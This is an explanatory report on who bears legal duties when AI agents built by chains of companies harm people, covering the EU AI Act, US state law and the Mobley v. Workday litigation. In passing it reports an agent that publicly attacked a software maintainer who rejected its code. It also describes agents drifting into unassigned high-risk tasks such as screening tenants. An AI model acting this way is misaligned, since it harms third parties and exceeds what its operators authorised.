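# Accountability gaps when AI agent decisions fall between recognized legal roles

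## Legal roles and the chain of companies behind an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI model joined to software that lets it plan steps, call tools and act with little human review. Businesses use agents to answer customers, screen applicants, write code and make purchases. Each agent usually involves several companies: a laboratory that trained the model, a start-up that built the agent, a platform that offers it and a business that uses it. Most legal duties depend on a party's role. Employers owe duties to job applicants, lenders to borrowers, and manufacturers to people their products injure. An accountability gap appears when an agent's decision harms someone and none of the companies involved fits the role that carries the duty, or when the company that fits it has no control over what the agent does.

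Some writers see no gap. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for example, puts final responsibility on the end user, who chose to use the whole chain of services. The more common view is that plenty of law exists but it fits badly. After a workshop of thirty experts in Valencia in March 2026, Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) argued in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* that the difficulty comes from duties that are tied to specific roles, contexts or sectors and do not map cleanly onto an agent's whole workflow.

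### What makes software an agent

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, divides an agent into three parts: a model that plans, a harness that turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back to it, and a scaffold that gives the model tools, memory and other services. Together they run a repeating loop of planning, acting and observing, and the report does not count software without this loop as an agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of thirty prominent agents at the end of 2025, selects agents by their behaviour instead. It includes only products that work with little oversight, pursue a high-level goal through at least three tool calls of their own, make real changes on a computer and cope with vague instructions.

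*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the human user's "goal autonomy", or freedom to set the aim, from the agent's "solution autonomy", or freedom to choose the means. The distinction is useful in law because a person can authorise a task without authorising, or even imagining, the step that causes the damage.

### The deployment chain

In an invented example, a landlord pays a letting contractor to find tenants. The contractor uses a rental platform, and the platform offers a leasing agent that a start-up built on a laboratory's model. The start-up reaches the model over an API, an interface through which one company's software uses another's. When a woman applies for a flat, the leasing agent calls another firm's income-checking agent to confirm her income. That agent matches her to the record of a different person with a similar name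 and reports that she earns too little. The leasing agent then sends her a refusal, although nobody at any of the six businesses has looked at her application.

All the parties between the model's developer and the person affected make up the agent deployment chain.

| Layer | What the party does | In the rental example |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Trains the model and fixes its general abilities and limits | The laboratory |
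| API access | Runs the model and returns its output on request; a cloud company may do this in the developer's place | The laboratory's API |
| Agent builder | Adds the harness, the scaffold and standing instructions | The start-up |
| Platform | Offers the agent to business customers and sets the terms and options | The rental platform |
| Contractor | Operates the service for a client from day to day | The letting contractor |
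| Client | Commissions the work and benefits from it | The landlord |
| User | Gives the agent its task | The contractor's employee who entered the letting criteria |
| Tool supplier | Provides a service, data or software that the agent calls while working | The income-checking firm |
| Affected person | Lives with the result and controls none of the above | The applicant |

A "deployer" is the organisation that puts an agent into use, though the EU AI Act has its own definitions of "deployer" and "provider".

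One company can fill several of these layers. OpenAI controls both the model and the surrounding software of its ChatGPT Agent, and can see how people use it. Most companies in the index by Staufer and colleagues, apart from the frontier laboratories and the Chinese developers, instead relied on another company's GPT, Claude or Gemini models. Staufer and colleagues illustrate this more common arrangement with Breeze, an agent-building product from the software company HubSpot, whose business customers make agents by filling in templates. HubSpot cannot anticipate every use, the customer cannot inspect the model, and neither can fully see what the other contributed to the finished agent.

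Each organisation in the chain can add its own system prompt, which is standing text that a model receives before any user's message. *Position is Power* (2025) points out that each organisation can see only its own contribution. If the start-up has told the leasing agent to treat doubtful income as insufficient, and the platform has told it to answer within a minute, the letting contractor may not know about either instruction. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that a model's developer, in this case the laboratory, cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only inside a particular agent with particular tools.

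Reed and colleagues conclude that no single party has a complete picture of how the system works. The business at the end of the chain may not know what risks it has taken on because suppliers keep known weaknesses confidential, because suppliers are unaware of a weakness, or because the risk lies in how the products are combined. The third case makes it hard to assign blame. Suppose the leasing agent sends only a name and a postcode, which is enough for most income checks, and the income-checking agent returns its closest match, which is fine for customers who also send a date of birth. If the match is a different person, the applicant can lose the flat even though both products worked as their makers intended.

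### When an agent recruits another company's agent

The parties in the table may not all be fixed when the contractor signs up. An orchestrator agent splits a task and hands parts of it to other agents, which may belong to other companies. Under the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), a technical standard for this, agents discover one another, exchange information about what they can do, and delegate tasks (*RAILS*, 2026). An agent that accepts a subtask may pass part of it on, so the first agent can be several steps removed from the one that finally acts. In the rental example, the income-checking agent might query a payroll-data agent at yet another firm. The contractor did not choose that firm and may never learn its name.

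Technical security does not solve this. Every agent in the chain can present a valid identity even when the last action can no longer be traced to a task that a human approved. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls this failure the attribution gap. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) make a related point in *Law at the Speed of AI*, using the example of two companies' payment agents. The agents' access keys establish that each may connect to the other's systems and what it can technically do there, but they contain no information about the credit agreement between the companies or the limits on what either agent may commit its owner to.

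Agents coordinate with each other less often than the protocols might suggest. Twenty of the thirty agents that Staufer and colleagues examined supported the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, but only six supported A2A. Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of companies in mid-2026 and found deliberate coordination between agents rare outside coding, where one agent commonly starts several helpers. The rental example is therefore somewhat more advanced than ordinary practice, but not by much, since the contractor would have had the same trouble finding out what went wrong if the income check had been a plain database query.

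### Duties follow a status

A legal role is a status that determines who owes a duty. For example, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation places its main duties on the "controller", the party that determines why and how to process personal data. A company whose software made a particular decision may or may not be the controller.

Similarly, many professional statutes attach a duty to a registered human being, as Blycha and colleagues note, and a firm can provide the regulated service only through such a person. An AI system that drafts or advises is neither a registered person nor a firm. Its work is attributed afterwards, "if at all", to whichever registered person is found to be behind it.

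Under the doctrine of vicarious liability, an employer is liable for wrongs that its employees commit at work. The doctrine requires an employee who did wrong, and when an AI agent acts there may be none. A company can still be directly liable for its own carelessness or its own statements, although *Who's Responsible for Agentic AI?*, an essay from the law firm Clifford Chance, treats the lack of an employee as a dead end. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada responsible for false information from its chatbot and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own actions. But the chain of companies in that case was short, because the customer was dealing with the airline, through its own chatbot, about its own fares.

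Legal status was a reasonably good proxy for control as long as the employer also hired the staff, gave the instructions and kept the files. Reed and colleagues trace the present difficulty to the assumption that status implies control. Regulators wrote their rules for businesses that understood the risks of their own activity and could act on them, but in an agent deployment chain, suppliers hold much of that knowledge and control.

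### Accountability, liability and contestability

These three words often stand in for one another, and the applicant has reason to keep them apart.

*No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) adopts the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a regulator or a parliament. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can question and judge that conduct, and the actor may face consequences. Liability is narrower, meaning a legal obligation to compensate someone or bear a penalty. Contestability is an affected person's practical ability to learn of a decision, challenge it and have it changed.

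Any one of them can exist without the others. An insurer might pay the applicant a year later without anyone explaining why she was turned down, which would be liability with very little accountability. A clerk might correct her record the same afternoon while every company denies wrongdoing. For someone who needs a home this month, the correction is probably worth more than the payment.

Contestability is also the easiest of the three to overlook when designing an agent, because the controls usually serve the customer. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) found clearly visible effects on third parties in 30 of the artefacts it studied, but these third parties rarely got notice, standing or a way to challenge the agent's actions. The party that grants an agent permission is often not the one that needs a remedy. In the rental example, the contractor can adjust the leasing agent's settings,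 while the applicant has only a rejection email.

### Four ways a role can fail

A role is **vacant** when no party in the chain meets its legal definition. Suppose a statute requires "the licensed person who assesses the application" to assess tenants fairly. If no licensed person assessed the application, no one holds that duty. Agency law, which governs acting on behalf of others, may also leave a role vacant. A principal is the person on whose behalf and under whose control another acts, and liability for the other's wrongs depends on the degree of control. The legal scholar Noam Kolt, whom Blycha and colleagues discuss, sees a perverse incentive in this rule, because a business could escape liability for its AI agent by failing to control it.

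In a **role without control**, the law holds a party responsible that cannot see or change what the agent does. The landlord may well owe duties to applicants, but has never seen the leasing agent's instructions and cannot change the income-checking firm's records. Nguyen and colleagues have a similar category, "nominal responsibility", for people who are responsible on paper but lack the authority to intervene. A landlord without control can still compensate the applicant but often cannot get the error corrected, so the applicant's next landlord may buy the same wrong record.

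A **disputed role** is one that several parties could hold but each assigns to another. The contractor says the platform's agent made the decision. The platform says it supplies software and the contractor sets the criteria, while the start-up blames the income data. The income-checking firm says it returned a match and refused nobody. All four may be telling the truth. Building AI systems from separate components encourages such disputes, according to *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), because companies take responsibility for the components they directly control and may ignore harm elsewhere in the chain. A court can eventually settle the dispute, but until then the applicant bears the delay and the cost of working out whom to sue.

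An **untraceable role-holder** is a person or company that meets the definition of a legal role but that nobody can identify or reach. Blycha and colleagues describe "orphan" agents whose deployer has dissolved, died or hidden its identity. In a milder case that has already occurred, an agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, published a personal attack on a volunteer maintainer of the Python charting library matplotlib after the maintainer rejected its code. The agent had a human-seeming name and accounts, and according to Nguyen and colleagues, its operator could not be identified for more than a week. Records of the agent's behaviour do not help much in such a case, because one can watch an anonymous actor in perfect detail "and still have no defendant" (*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, 2026).

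One refusal can involve several of these failures because each role carries different duties. The landlord might hold one role without having control, while two other companies disagree over who holds another.

### Missing blame and missing roles

Accountability gaps in computing predate AI agents. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum published *Accountability in a Computerized Society*, which named "many hands" as one of four barriers to holding anyone answerable for computer failures. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, restates the argument. When many people contribute to a system, the most visible cause of a mishap is often far from the relevant decision. Nissenbaum found the problem inside companies, between teams writing separate modules, between interacting programs, and between software and hardware. The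 2022 paper adds ready-made models, which many people have already shaped before anyone builds on them. It nonetheless treats tracing the resulting harm as a technical challenge that people can address.

Ownership without liability, another of the four barriers, is closer to the lawyer's problem. Software companies claimed the benefits of owning their products but used their terms of service to disclaim responsibility for what the products did.

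Andreas Matthias, also a philosopher, named the "responsibility gap" in 2004. He was concerned with machines that learn. If neither the maker nor the operator can predict what such a machine will do, blaming either seems unfair, and there may be nobody else to blame. *AUDITA* (2026), a proposal for auditing groups of agents, calls this the seminal observation and notes that later work split it into four gaps, in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. Matthias's problem would arise even if a single company had built every part of the leasing system, as long as that company could not have foreseen the refusal.

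A gap in moral blame can occur without a gap in legal roles, and vice versa. Under strict liability, the law can make a party pay without finding it at fault. Cooper and colleagues observe that an institution may designate someone as accountable because that party has money, can explain what happened or holds a certain office. There can therefore be a clear defendant even when no one in the chain is to blame. Conversely, suppose an engineer at the income-checking firm knew that matching on names produced errors and did nothing about it. The engineer is easy to blame, but if the relevant duty binds only landlords, the applicant has no claim under it against the firm.

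The two gaps also call for different remedies. A legislature can fill a vacant role by rewriting a definition, but it cannot make the landlord blameworthy for a mismatched record that the landlord had no means of seeing. Nguyen and colleagues compare answerability with a company directorship, which exists only because an institution's rules create it and confer it on someone. They argue that some arrangements of actors, systems and institutions make accountability unachievable whatever effort anyone puts in, partly because nobody can sue or punish an AI system. That is a good reason not to give the role to the agent, but a weaker reason to give up on assigning it to one of the six businesses around the agent. Nguyen and colleagues accept that accountability can become possible if the arrangement changes.

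## Provider, deployer and the suppliers who are neither under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, tries to give each company behind an AI product a role and a matching set of duties. It has no separate legal category for agents. In the AI Act Service Desk's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the European Commission says the existing definitions are "sufficient to cover AI agents", although it calls its thinking on the subject "only preliminary". The Commission is probably right, since an agent easily meets the definition of an AI system. It is harder to determine which company in a particular chain has to comply with the rules.

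### Model provider, system provider and deployer

The Act regulates models and systems separately. A general-purpose AI model can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many products. An AI system is a working product, such as the leasing agent. *AI Agents under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent built on another company's model therefore involves two regulated objects, which may have different providers.

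Article 3 defines a provider as anyone who develops a system or model, or has one developed, and markets it or puts the system into service under their own name or trademark, whether or not they charge for it. A rental platform that commissions an agent and sells it under its own brand is therefore the provider, even if it wrote none of the code. A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity.

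Model providers must document what their models can do and where they fail, and share this information with the companies that build on those models. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act treats as carrying "systemic risk", must also assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office.

The provider of a high-risk AI system has the heaviest duties. It must manage risks, control the quality of its data, write technical documentation, design the system for human oversight and make it accurate and robust. Before the system goes on sale, the provider must complete a conformity assessment (a formal check against these requirements) and register the system in an EU database. Afterwards, it must monitor the system and report serious incidents. The deployer of a high-risk system has fewer duties, mainly to follow the provider's instructions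 and watch for risks in use. Outside the high-risk category, the Act requires little of either party beyond obeying its general prohibitions and telling people when they are dealing with AI.

Supervision is split the same way, with national authorities generally supervising systems and the AI Office supervising models. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt explain in *Regulating AI Agents* that the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments to the Act, also makes the AI Office responsible for a system when the same company developed the system and its underlying model. The rental chain would still have two supervisors because its laboratory and start-up are separate companies.

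### High-risk status depends on intended purpose

A system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be a product, or a safety component of a product, that already needs an outside safety assessment under EU law. Or its intended purpose may appear in Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas, including employment, education and essential services. The provider sets the intended purpose in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation.

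This works well enough for a CV-ranking program but badly for a general office agent, which can rank CVs one day and book flights the next. It also gives the agent's provider a reason to describe the product vaguely. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, would treat high-risk uses as part of a system's intended purpose if the provider presents the system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude those uses. A disclaimer in the terms of service does not help if the examples or marketing contradict it. For example, a start-up could not rely on terms that forbid tenant screening if its demonstration video showed the system ranking applicants for a flat.

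The draft also covers providers that split a system into harmless-looking pieces. If several AI systems together materially influence a decision about a person, the European Commission would classify them as one system. Article 6(3) normally exempts components that do only narrow procedural or preparatory work, but the exemption would not apply if the combined system shaped key aspects of the decision. The draft expressly extends this to agents whose linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose. Adding a human reviewer would not change the system's purpose, so a provider could not avoid high-risk classification just by requiring an employee to approve each refusal.

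These guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The consultation on the draft closed on 23 July 2026, and the Commission has promised a final version by the end of the year, according to the compliance company Secure Privacy.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus moved their start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), reports that the amendments appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and took effect three days later. Systems on the market before the Act's cut-off date are generally exempt from the high-risk rules unless their design changes significantly, so some agents will remain exempt for longer.

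### Is the leasing agent high-risk?

Suppose the flat is in the EU and the agent, a new product, refuses the applicant in 2028. Annex III does not mention letting flats. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* sets out the four parts of the annex's entry on essential services: public benefits, creditworthiness, life and health insurance, and emergency calls. Because the list is exhaustive, an agent that picked tenants by application date would not be high-risk, however much the decision mattered to them.

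The income check may bring the leasing agent into the high-risk category. The European Commission describes a creditworthiness evaluation as an assessment of a person's ability and willingness to pay for a service or repay credit, and notes that businesses other than banks may carry one out. It also gives the example of a credit agency whose system is high-risk even though someone else uses its scores to help decide on access to housing. A leasing agent that judges whether an applicant can afford the rent seems close enough to count, although a landlord's lawyer could argue that a pass-or-fail income threshold is cruder than anything the drafters had in mind.

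The income-checking firm has better arguments. If its agent had returned only a salary figure, the firm could argue that it retrieved data and did not evaluate anyone. That argument is harder to maintain because the agent reported that the applicant earns too little. If the firm markets its product mainly as a way to catch forged payslips, it could also argue that the product is a fraud-detection system, which the draft guidelines exclude from this category even when its output later feeds a creditworthiness assessment.

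The rule on linked modules counts against both arguments. A component keeps its exemption for preparatory work only if it is genuinely separable and does not feed outputs that materially influence an individual case. This income report decided the case. The better reading is that the leasing agent and the income check together form a high-risk system. The draft does not settle who the provider of that combined system is. The Commission has said that separate guidelines on Article 25 will cover responsibilities along the chain.

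### How another company becomes the provider

Article 25 moves the provider's duties to a distributor, importer, deployer or any other third party in three situations, according to the current wording in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*.

The first is rebranding. A company that puts its name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market becomes its provider, though the parties may allocate the duties differently by contract. The rental platform would become the provider if it sold the start-up's agent under its own name. The second is substantially modifying a high-risk system that remains high-risk afterwards. The letting contractor might do this by adding a feature that scores applicants' video interviews.

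The third is a change of purpose. A company becomes the new provider if it changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, in a way that makes it high-risk. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, gives the example of a company that licenses a chat assistant and builds a tool on it to filter job applicants. The company can become the provider without making any technical change to the assistant. Schnurr finds the law much less clear when human resources staff rank candidates themselves but ask a general assistant to summarise the CVs. A low threshold for what counts as a change of purpose would turn many ordinary users into providers, with duties written for software companies.

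After any of these events, the first provider stops being the provider of that specific system but must cooperate closely with the new provider. The Digital Omnibus specified that this cooperation can involve technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing and validation. The duty remains subject to the protection of trade secrets.

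Under a large exception, the first provider owes no cooperation if it has "clearly specified" that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. In practice, this matters for the third situation, because in the other two the system was already high-risk.

The exception has a reasonable purpose. A company that sells a writing assistant and tells customers not to screen tenants with it should not have to prepare high-risk paperwork for any customer who ignores the instruction. But a thorough exclusion that keeps the original product out of the high-risk category also leaves a customer who repurposes it without a right to the information needed to comply. If the letting contractor repurposed a product this way, it would hold the provider's role without control.

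Article 25(4) requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies an AI system, model, tool, service, component or process for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to meet its obligations. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. The AI Office may publish model contract terms for voluntary use.

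Applied to the rental example, the scheme gives roughly the following result.

| Party | Likely position under the Act | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Model provider | Selling a finished agent under its own name |
| Start-up | Provider of the leasing agent | The platform selling the agent as its own |
| Rental platform | Distributor | Rebranding or substantially modifying the agent |
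| Letting contractor | Deployer | Turning a general assistant into a tenant-screening tool |
| Landlord | Probably neither provider nor deployer | Running the agent directly, as a business |
| Income-checking firm | Component supplier, and perhaps provider of its own high-risk system | Whether its agent judges ability to pay or only returns a figure |
| Payroll-data firm that the income-checking agent finds for itself | Unclear | Whether its service counts as part of the leasing system |

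### Tool suppliers

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt consider tool suppliers perhaps the hardest case. An agent's abilities and risks depend heavily on the tools it can call, but the suppliers of those tools are often neither model providers nor system providers. The Act deals with these suppliers mainly through the written agreements in Article 25(4). *Regulating AI Agents* leaves open whether such agreements can produce the information sharing and technical cooperation needed to oversee agents.

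The income check illustrates this weakness. Article 25(4) would require the start-up and the income-checking firm to agree on what information the start-up needs. It does not directly require the firm to match people accurately, monitor its error rate or tell anyone when a record is found to be wrong. If the firm used an ordinary database query instead of an agent, it would not be supplying an AI system, so it could not itself be a provider. The agreement would then be its only connection to the Act, and the Act would not require that agreement if the leasing agent fell outside the high-risk category.

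The paper traces this to a broader problem. Under the Act, companies further down the supply chain are expected to manage risks using assurances and disclosures from those further up, which can leave a company with a legal role but no control. The paper suggests that the AI Office or another central body pool the information companies already collect under the Act. That body could at least see patterns that no single provider can. This would help a regulator sooner than it would help the applicant.

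### Agents that find their own suppliers

A provider can make an agreement under Article 25(4) only with a supplier it knows about, and the start-up does not know in advance which payroll-data agent its income-checking agent will find. Article 25(4) covers services that a high-risk system has "used or integrated". On a broad reading, a single query counts as use, so the start-up needs a contract with a firm it did not know its product would consult. A narrow reading makes the Act workable but means that it does not cover the payroll-data firm.

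The linked-module rule only partly solves this problem, Nugteren argues in *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*. Nugteren, a policy fellow at the Mila institute in Quebec who also works on responsible AI at Microsoft, welcomes the Commission's approach but says the rule covers only configurations that jointly serve one high-risk purpose. Dangers can also arise when separately controlled agents interact and none of their configurations has such a purpose, and the rule does not cover these.

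The Act does require providers to consider interactions between systems. They must identify reasonably foreseeable risks before sale under Article 9, and their monitoring after sale must include interactions with other systems where relevant under Article 72(2). Nugteren objects that each provider does this only for its own product. No provider can test its system with every possible partner, but as protocols for connecting agents spread, it becomes harder for providers to claim that a partner was unforeseeable. Deployers are no better placed, because the Act gives them no standard way to specify what they require when agents work together or to check that those requirements are met.

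Nugteren cites a 2024 experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt as evidence that parts that are safe separately can be unsafe together. A combination of two models, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B, produced vulnerable software in 43% of cases, against less than 3% for either alone. The experiment studied adversaries who deliberately combine models, so the figure does not estimate how often cooperating agents fail by accident. It does show why it is not enough for each component to pass its own test.

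Nugteren would divide the work according to what each party can see. Model providers would document what they know about how their models interact and state where they have not tested this. System providers and deployers would test the agent in the setting where it works. Nugteren also favours considering an agent's autonomy and access to sensitive tools, as well as its purpose, when deciding whether it is high-risk. The Commission could do some of this through its power to amend Annex III.

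Nannini and colleagues advise providers to start with an exhaustive inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects, because these determine which laws apply far more than the agent's internal design does. A recruitment agent and a coding agent may share nearly the same architecture and have very different obligations. The advice is sensible for an agent with a fixed set of tools, but no provider can complete such an inventory for an agent that chooses its own partners. For a high-risk product, it may be safest to confine the agent to approved suppliers. This would lose much of the convenience of protocols like A2A but keep Article 25(4) workable.

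### People who run agents for themselves

The Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use an AI system for personal, non-professional activity, so private users do not have a deployer's duties. This is harmless for most software, such as a chatbot used at home, but a personal agent can send messages, publish text and fill in forms that affect strangers. If the person who ran the OpenClaw agent that attacked the matplotlib maintainer did so as a hobby, that person was not a deployer under the Act.

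The provider of the underlying program might still have duties, but the serious ones depend on the system being classified as high-risk, and publishing an insult is not a use listed in Annex III. No one is then the deployer, even if the user's identity is known. The user may still be liable under ordinary civil law, since the exception removes only duties under the AI Act.

It can be unclear whether a small landlord's use of an agent is personal or professional. Someone who lets out a spare room and asks a personal agent to choose between applicants is earning money, but may not think of this as a profession. If the activity is personal, the applicant deals with an agent that has no deployer. If it is professional, a person with one room to let may have a deployer's duties, and perhaps a provider's too if the agent's maker had clearly excluded tenant screening.

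### When gradual change becomes a substantial modification

The second route in Article 25 depends on whether a system has been substantially modified. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change made after the system goes on the market that was not foreseen in the initial conformity assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed. A substantially modified system needs a new conformity assessment. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and documented them.

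Schnurr gives examples of changes that are hard to classify. A customer might adjust the weights on a hiring tool through the vendor's settings page, changing who gets an interview without touching the code. A vendor might replace the underlying model with a newer one that predicts much better or worse. Whether either change is substantial depends partly on how broadly the provider wrote its original assessment, so providers can write it strategically to influence who carries the burden of later changes.

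Schnurr's hospital example is closer to the rental chain. One system estimates a patient's risk before surgery, and others use that estimate to suggest anaesthetic doses and set the threshold for alarms on the ward. The vendor of the risk system releases a planned update that makes its estimates more accurate for elderly patients. The update is not a substantial modification, but the other systems now receive scores outside the range on which their makers validated them. The alarms may become less reliable even though nobody has changed the alarm system.

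An agent's behaviour may also change without anyone modifying it. It may store memories of earlier tasks and act on them later, so that a leasing agent, for example, gradually comes to treat short employment histories as a warning sign. Nugteren observes that the legal definition treats modifications as discrete events, and asks for guidance on when autonomous learning calls for reassessment. Under Article 25, a party that *makes* a substantial modification becomes a provider, but it is doubtful whether a contractor makes one simply by using the agent every day.

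The same question arises when an agent's purpose changes. Schnurr considers a general agent that has access to an organisation's systems and begins contributing to a high-risk task no one assigned to it. For example, a letting contractor might tell an office agent to clear its inbox, and the agent might then start sorting rental applicants by likely ability to pay. Schnurr concludes that Article 25(1)(c) is poorly suited to a purpose that emerges from the agent's own behaviour. If the vendor had not properly excluded such uses, the draft guidelines would probably make it responsible. If it had excluded them, it could well be that no one holds the provider role.

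Nannini and colleagues take the strictest view. In April 2026, before the draft guidelines appeared, they concluded that a high-risk agent cannot currently satisfy the Act's essential requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways that cannot be traced. This view has the advantage of leaving an identifiable company in breach, since a provider should not have marketed an agent whose changes it could not follow. But someone has to notice the drift, and a provider that cannot trace it will have difficulty reporting it.

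### Developers and deployers in US state law

Colorado's 2024 AI statute, Senate Bill 24-205, uses a similar pair of roles. A developer creates or substantially modifies an AI system, and a deployer uses a high-risk one. The two laws differ most in what makes a system high-risk. In Colorado, a system is high-risk if it makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a consequential decision, and the statute lists housing among the subjects of such decisions, so the applicant would not have to argue that an income check is a credit assessment. The deployer would also have to give her a chance to correct wrong personal data, which is the remedy she needs.

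The main duty in Colorado's law, however, is to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, and confusing two people with similar names may not be discriminatory. In 2025 the legislature postponed the law's start date from February 2026 to 30 June 2026. The 2024 text is therefore useful for comparing ways to divide duties, but not as a statement of current Colorado law.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act avoid the problem of intended purpose. *Regulating AI Agents* explains that they base the heavier obligations on characteristics of the developer, and so cover only large developers. Of the companies involved in refusing the applicant, probably only the laboratory could be large enough to be covered.

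## Hiring, housing and credit decisions made by vendors and intermediaries

If the applicant lived in the United States, the most important laws for her would be much older than any AI statute. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits discrimination by employers, employment agencies and unions. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 prohibits refusing someone a home because of race or national origin, among other grounds. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act applies to creditors. The Fair Credit Reporting Act applies to consumer reporting agencies, which collect or evaluate information about people and sell reports on them, and to the businesses that use those reports.

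Most of these legal labels describe whoever used to make the decision. When a vendor's software screens applicants, the employer can say it never considered the person rejected, and the vendor can say it had no job to offer.

However, the wording of these laws leaves some room to cover vendors. Title VII treats "any agent" of an employer as an employer. The Fair Housing Act prohibits making a home unavailable for discriminatory reasons and doesn't specify who must do it. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a creditor includes anyone who regularly participates in credit decisions, so a company whose model approves loans for a bank may qualify. In its 2023 SCHUFA ruling on data protection, the EU's Court of Justice similarly treated a credit score as a decision in its own right when the lender draws strongly on it.

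The main American cases about screening software depend on disparate impact. Under this doctrine, a plaintiff need not prove that anyone meant to discriminate, only that a practice disproportionately harms a protected group and lacks an adequate justification. In an April 2025 executive order, the president told federal agencies to give such cases low priority, which leaves enforcement largely to private plaintiffs.

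### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that used screening software from Workday. All of them rejected him, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers, as Chang recounts in the *Stanford Law Review* essay *Algorithm as Agent*.

Mobley first had to fit Workday into one of the statutory roles. In July 2024, Rita Lin, a federal judge in northern California, ruled that the facts he alleged did not make Workday an employment agency. An employment agency procures workers for employers or jobs for workers, whereas Workday sorted people who had already applied.

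Mobley also argued that Workday was the employers' agent, in the legal sense of a party acting for another. Lin let this claim proceed because employers had allegedly delegated to Workday their traditional function of rejecting and advancing candidates. She contrasted Workday with the maker of a spreadsheet that an employer uses to filter out everyone over forty. The spreadsheet applies the employer's rule, whereas Workday's software was allegedly "participating in the decisionmaking process". Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* notes that the ruling relied heavily on how much the software decided automatically.

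Workday objected that this reading of "agent" would make the narrower category of employment agency pointless. Lin answered that the two roles carry different duties, according to Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII*. An employment agency may not refuse, on prohibited grounds, to refer people for jobs, while an employer's agent must follow the rules on hiring, firing, pay and promotion. Lin dismissed the intentional discrimination claims but let the disparate impact claims proceed.

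At this stage a court assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so Lin decided only that Workday could be an agent. Neither she nor a jury has found that it was one or that it discriminated.

In May 2025 Lin preliminarily certified a nationwide collective of applicants aged forty and over, allowing them to be notified of the age claim and join it. Workday had argued that its tools affected applicants differently from one employer to the next. According to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025), Lin found that the alleged "unified policy" of using Workday's AI to score, sort, rank or screen applicants raised a sufficient common question. Workday disclosed that it had processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. That July, Lin extended the collective to cover features from HiredScore, a company Workday had bought in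 2024. Workday could exclude a customer only by showing that the customer had received no scores or rankings, or had never screened anyone with them.

The 2026 rulings mostly kept the case alive:

- Workday argued that federal age law does not let job applicants bring disparate-impact claims at all. HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts have agreed with that position. Lin did not, and in July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. That is the latest ruling on the main dispute.
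- In June she allowed claims under California law because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there. She also revived one plaintiff's disability claim, which alleges that the screening drew on patterns of medical leave and treatment.
- In May a magistrate judge held that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's bias-testing data, because its lawyers had curated the data (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*).

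On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to dissolve the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined, and to refuse wider classes based on race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday says that two companies built the three features at issue, that each customer switches them on and configures them, and that there is no evidence its AI scored most of those who joined. The plaintiffs' declarations describe the same rejections or silence from both the 112 employers that had enabled a feature and the nearly 500 that had not. Workday also argues that a court would have to judge job by job whether it acted as an agent, because recruiters at each employer decided whom to reject. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

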